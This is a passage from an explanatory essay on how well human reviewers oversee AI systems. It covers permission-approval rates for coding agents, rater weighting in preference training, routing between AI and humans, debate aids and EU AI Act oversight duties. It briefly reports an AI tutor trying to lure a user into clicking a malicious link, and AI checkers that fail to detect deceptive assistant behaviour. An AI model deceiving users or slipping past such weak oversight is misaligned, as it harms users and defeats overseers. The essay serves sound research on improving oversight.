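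There are less flattering explanations for the rise in interruptions. Users who have switched approvals off can no longer stop the agent by refusing an action, so some of their interruptions may only replace refusals. Experienced users may also set harder tasks, on which the agent needs more correction, and people who disliked the agent may have given up before becoming experienced. The Decoder considers the rise in interruptions small compared with the rise in autonomy. *From Delegation to Action Approval* says little is known about whether developers who grant more autonomy check actions more carefully.

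A second Anthropic study, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 sessions, in which Claude rated how much each user seemed to know about the task. Experts handed over more work per instruction, with each instruction setting off about 12 actions by the agent, compared with about 5 for novices. Experts also recovered more often when a session ran into trouble, with 15% of these sessions still ending in verified success, compared with 4% for novices.

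The measure of expertise is partly circular. Claude based it on how precise a user's instructions were, what the user asked the agent to verify, and whether the user tended to correct the agent or the reverse, so catching errors itself counted as evidence of expertise. The link between expertise and delegation still shows that people who checked and corrected the agent more also let it do more at a time. Precise instructions might also produce this link, because an agent with clear instructions can work longer without asking questions.

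*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested oversight with known errors. Participants reviewed an agent's work in two rounds, and 71 of their attempts involved a hidden defect. In 35 of these, they ran a check that could reveal the defect, but in five of the 35 they saw the evidence and didn't realise what it meant. They did better in the second round without checking more often, apparently because their checks were better targeted, so a developer who only counted checks would have missed the improvement.

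Approving individual actions is a much weaker form of oversight. Users of Claude Code accept 97% of permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those requests are probably harmless, so even careful users would accept many of them. But the company also paid 1,053 professional testers to work with the agent and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They may have been less careful than usual because they were working in a test environment and had no code of their own to lose. Anthropic was also using the results to argue for automated checks.

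The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts work. Some rejections will reflect a change of mind rather than an error in the plan, but these users evidently don't approve everything. Their permission clicks alone would make nearly all of them look like people who defer heavily to AI.

Repetition may be part of the reason. Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other requests. Experienced users who switch off routine approvals may therefore lose less oversight than it seems, and could even catch more problems if they use the attention they save to check plans and results.

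## Trials of ways to correct for weak or unrepresentative reviewers

The simplest correction is to give each person equal weight, however many ratings they leave. In the earlier invented example, where the less careful half of users leave 40 ratings each and the others leave 10, the feedback misses 70% of errors. If the developer averages each person's miss rate instead, the figure falls to 55%, the average user's miss rate. Limiting everyone to 20 ratings would bring it down to 63%. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, used a limit like this in trials at Google DeepMind. In one trial they analysed only the first 28 ratings from each person, though their aim was to allow for differences in working speed.

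Counting people equally only partly corrects for who leaves feedback, because people who never rate anything still have no influence. At Meta, where about one message in a thousand received a heart, that would be most users. A developer would have to ask a random sample of users for ratings to hear from them. Counting people equally also doesn't make them better at catching errors, and the average user still misses 55% of them.

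Counting users equally can also make the feedback less accurate. If the careful half leave most of the ratings, the raw feedback contains more of the errors than the average user would catch, and equal counting removes that advantage. A developer who cares about accuracy therefore needs to know which users rate most before correcting for the imbalance.

### Weighting raters by reliability

A developer could instead give more weight to better raters. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) defines a rating's weight, w, as the probability that it passes on the true preference and not its opposite. Suppose the model being trained puts the chance that answer A is truly better at 90%. The chance that a rater votes for A is then:

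w × 0.9 + (1 − w) × 0.1

With w = 1 this is 90%, and with w = 0.75 it is 70%. With w = 0.5 it is 50% whatever the model predicts, so the model learns nothing from the rating. When w is below 0.5, a vote for A counts as evidence for the other answer.

Giving each reviewer a single weight would work badly for those who defer heavily. A reviewer who is easily misled by confident errors might deserve a weight near 1 on most comparisons but below 0.5 when a confident wrong answer is compared with a hesitant right one.

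The developer also needs a way to set the weights. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) estimate them without knowing any right answers. Their method estimates the true preference in each comparison from the ratings, scores each rater against those estimates, and uses the scores to improve the estimates, repeating this until the results settle. They report better results than standard training methods on alignment benchmarks.

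The method assumes that raters make their mistakes independently. When raters mark answers right or wrong, the method can handle one who approves everything, because a verdict that never changes carries no information about any particular answer. Raters who copy from the same source are a bigger problem. Suppose three of five raters paste every question into the same chatbot, which is right 80% of the time, while the other two work alone and are each right 90% of the time. The three copiers always agree, so the method will probably treat the chatbot's verdicts as correct. It will then score the copiers as perfect and the better raters as only 74% reliable (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2).

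AI judges tend to make the same errors. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine AI judges provided about as much information as 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item in the whole test. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten AI judges provided about as much information as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. *JABER* (2026) describes a method that considers two explanations for agreement, that the judges are right or that they share a bias, and updates both as new judgements arrive. These results don't measure how much human raters share errors, but raters who rely on AI would pick up some of the errors that AI judges share.

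Another kind of weighting corrects for how people use the rating scale. Some raters give high scores to nearly everything, and a developer who has only a few ratings from someone can't tell generosity from luck. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, uses a standard statistical remedy called shrinkage, which pulls each rater's estimate towards the average for all raters, and pulls harder when there is less data:

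weight on the rater's own record = variance between raters / (variance between raters + uncertainty in this rater's record)

Suppose the average rater gives a typical answer 60 out of 100, and raters' true averages have a standard deviation of 10 (a variance of 100). One rater's first four scores average 80, and their scores have a standard deviation of 20. The variance of that four-score average is 20²/4 = 100, so their own average gets a weight of a half and the estimate is 70. If their average is still 80 after 36 scores, the weight rises to 0.9 and the estimate to 78.

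Raj applied shrinkage to both the baseline and the stretch of each person's scale, using scores from 1,394 people. This predicted their other scores with 8.58% less error than a single formula for everyone, compared with 7.02% less when each person was fitted separately without shrinkage. But the reward model picked the answer people preferred 68.3% of the time both with and without the correction. Rescaling someone's scores doesn't change which of two answers they put first, so shrinkage can correct for how generously someone scores but not for poor judgement.

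### Planting known errors

Developers can mix answers they know to be right or wrong into a rater's ordinary work, rather than relying on agreement. They can then measure misses and false alarms separately, as Beck and colleagues did with their emissions tables. This shows which raters can tell right answers from wrong ones, but it doesn't improve their judgement.

A developer who tests reviewers only on planted errors might end up selecting sceptics. Such a test would count the extra errors they catch as a clear improvement, but would not measure how many right answers they reject. Among 1,000 answers of which 50 are wrong, the invented sceptic from the earlier comparison would catch only seven or eight more errors than the enthusiast, and would reject 95 more right answers.

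Grading individual workers takes many planted errors. Beck and colleagues scored each worker on four wrong values, which is enough to compare large groups but too few to judge one person. A worker who misses 30% of errors on average would miss at least two out of four about a third of the time. Even with 25 planted errors, the margin of error for a worker who misses half of them is about plus or minus 20 percentage points.

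The planted errors also have to resemble the errors that reviewers most need to catch. The workers in Beck and colleagues' study caught misspelt values far more often than errors of understanding, so many people who can't catch errors of understanding would pass a test full of misspellings.

It would also be hard to justify ethically giving an ordinary user with a cold a false answer about paracetamol, even though a developer can give one to a paid rater. The developer could instead have experts check a random sample of the answers users have already rated, which would measure how often users miss errors without creating new ones.

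A test also leaves the developer to decide what to do with people who fail it. Pay combined with immediate feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants, but a small bonus didn't help Beck and colleagues' workers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) recommends letting raters answer "unsure" without penalty. That would keep some guesses out of the data if raters know when they are guessing.

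### Sending people only the doubtful answers

A developer can also have AI check most answers and people check the rest, which is called routing or hybridization. This changes which answers the reviewers see without changing the reviewers.

Jain and colleagues tried this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini model. An AI fact-checker searched the web and judged each sentence 50 times, and the share of matching verdicts was its confidence score. The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI only 60.5%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

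*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader trial that found almost no gain from routing. It used questions on science, long texts, factual searches and deceptive AI behaviour. The AI was GPT-5-mini, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken. It got 68.9% of the test questions right, the majority vote of human raters got 49.9%, and the best routing method got 69.3%.

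People were right and the AI wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so perfect routing could have reached about 78% accuracy. The AI's confidence was a poor guide to which questions to route to people. On the tests of whether an assistant was behaving deceptively, the AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right verdicts from its wrong ones. Routing by confidence therefore misses the errors an AI makes with confidence, which matter most for oversight.

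### Showing reviewers the AI's best two answers

Xu and colleagues also tried to help people with the questions the AI was least confident about. They showed participants the AI's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. The table shows how often participants were right on 122 such questions, when the AI's final answer was right and when it was wrong.

| AI's final answer | People unaided | People shown two answers | Gain |
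|---|---|---|---|
| Right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | 17.4 points |
| Wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | 5.3 points (not significant) |

Xu and colleagues interpret this as over-reliance, since people adopted one of the AI's suggestions 61.0% of the time even when its final answer was wrong. But the suggestions didn't make people less accurate on those questions, and may have helped slightly. Given the margins of error, the difference between the two gains could also be due to chance, and only 46 people took part in this condition.

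When the AI was wrong, people who rejected its suggestions still got only 28.9% right, so many of them didn't know the answer. But a reviewer whose job is to flag errors can usefully reject a wrong answer without knowing the right one, so this trial may understate how much such people could contribute as reviewers.

In another version, the AI split each question into smaller ones and passed those it was unsure about to people. This helped with chains of factual lookups but failed on all 17 questions about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor was trying to get a user to click a malicious link. The AI split the question about this conversation into ten questions about gardening, the topic of the chat, and none was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously.

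### Evidence, critiques and debates

Jain and colleagues compared nine kinds of help on sentences where their AI fact-checker had low confidence. The most effective was showing raters the AI's search results and selected quotations, without its reasoning or verdict. Raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the AI's verdict was right, and didn't fall where it was wrong (64.0%, compared with 61.5% unaided). If disagreeing with the hidden verdict counts as rejecting it, raters' ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones (d′) rose from about 0.85 to 1.2. This is one of the few interventions that seem to have improved people's judgement itself.

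Showing raters the AI's reasoning and verdict along with the evidence raised their accuracy to 86% where the AI was right, but made them significantly less accurate than unaided raters where it was wrong. Routing reached 91.3% accuracy overall when the human verdicts were based on the evidence alone.

The benefit didn't last. When Jain and colleagues returned to the same pool of raters, who had more practice by then, unaided accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing them the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence now reduced accuracy. Practice at checking may help as much as a better interface, at least for tasks like this one.

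Looking things up doesn't always help either. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had people check long GPT-4 answers by searching online, and the participants became more confident in the answers even when the answers were wrong. In a separate study with 192 people, reading the model's arguments for both possible answers improved accuracy where the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. Recchia and colleagues usefully propose judging a reviewing method by whether it does better than accepting everything the model says.

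AI-written critiques give raters a list of possible flaws. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024) found that people reviewing code wrote more complete critiques with an AI critic's help than without it. These assisted reviewers also reported fewer nonexistent problems than the AI did alone, so they were catching some of its false alarms.

In a debate, two AIs argue for opposing answers and a human judge decides between them. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using little-known scientific and technological topics. About half the judges started from a false belief. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. When a single AI argued for one answer, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before and 48.8% after).

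However, the debate group had more room to improve, because the two groups differed by ten points before they had read anything. With about 100 people in each group, the nine-point gap afterwards could also be due to chance.

Small groups of judges did best when they read a debate and then voted, with more weight given to those who felt more confident. Their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. Discussing the question as a group did not improve accuracy further. Confidence may be a worse guide to accuracy in ordinary chats, where nobody argues the other side. Shaw and Nave's participants were no less confident when they happened to receive more wrong advice.

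Debates may also give less help to the reviewers who need it most. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), which used claims about COVID-19, the benefits of debate over a single AI adviser were greatest for judges who already held mainstream scientific views.

Smaller changes to the interface have had less testing. *Project KALEIDOSCOPE* (Tan, Jaggi and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool from Singapore's government technology agency in which reviewers see an AI's suggested label but must pick one themselves instead of clicking "approve". AI judges can then score the remaining answers only if their agreement with the human labels is at least 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The pilot had eight users and no comparison group, so the effect on automation bias is unknown.

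The check is also weaker than it looks because the reviewers see an AI's suggestions before they label anything. In Schroeder and colleagues' study, seeing GPT-4's suggestions changed people's labels enough to raise GPT-4's score on a similar scale from 0.47 to 0.79, which would have put it above a threshold of 0.5.

### What EU law asks of human overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems, such as those for recruitment or credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, and override or stop the system.

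Article 14 generally requires that two people with the necessary competence, training and authority confirm a match from a system that identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use any high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the same qualities.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems with uses the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already regulates. The duties don't generally cover people who rate chatbot answers.

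Telling reviewers that AI can mislead them is a weak remedy on its own. Jain and colleagues warned their raters in several places that the AI's information could mislead them, and the raters still relied on it too much when they saw its reasoning and verdict. Article 14 sets no maximum miss rate, so an organisation could train its overseers about automation bias without finding out how many errors they catch. Planting errors for overseers to find would be a direct way to check.

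### Whether to discount people who defer

Weighting or selecting raters by accuracy treats a rating as evidence of whether an answer is right. One objection is that ratings also express what people want from a system they use, so discounting the ratings of those who defer to it denies them a say because they trust it. This could also affect some groups more than others. Among the workers Beck and colleagues studied, those under 35 missed more errors than older workers, and miss rates differed between ethnic groups, so dismissing the weakest checkers would change who is represented.

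The strength of the objection depends on the purpose of the rating, and Coyne's three models help to separate the cases. The objection has little force when raters are extending the designers' own judgement, for example by applying a company's policy on harassment, because the designers can check the raters' labels against their own and overrule them freely.

Coyne holds that when raters provide evidence about a fact, developers should favour people with relevant expertise and may exclude others. When ratings are instead evidence about what a community believes, such as whether a joke is offensive, raters need no special qualification. Their disagreement is then part of what the developer wants to measure, so discounting people who defer would distort the result.

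The objection is strongest where raters have some authority to decide how a system should behave, such as how readily it should give opinions on politics. Coyne argues that these raters should be a random or representative sample of the public, and that it makes no sense to judge them by how often they agree.

Even so, the objection doesn't justify leaving ordinary user feedback as it is. In Coyne's account, raters have this authority only because they belong to a representative group and the developer has agreed to be bound by that group. People who happen to press thumbs up are not a representative group, and someone who presses it 40 times shouldn't get 40 votes. A developer who took the objection seriously would invite a random sample of users and count each person once.

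A single thumbs up can serve several of these purposes. The person who took both medicines may have liked the chatbot's clear, friendly tone and believed its false answer. Coyne recommends asking about separate qualities and treating each according to its purpose. A developer could then count everyone's verdict on tone equally, and weight verdicts on accuracy by how well each person catches planted errors. Users may find it hard to judge the two separately, though, because a confident tone helps make a wrong answer convincing.
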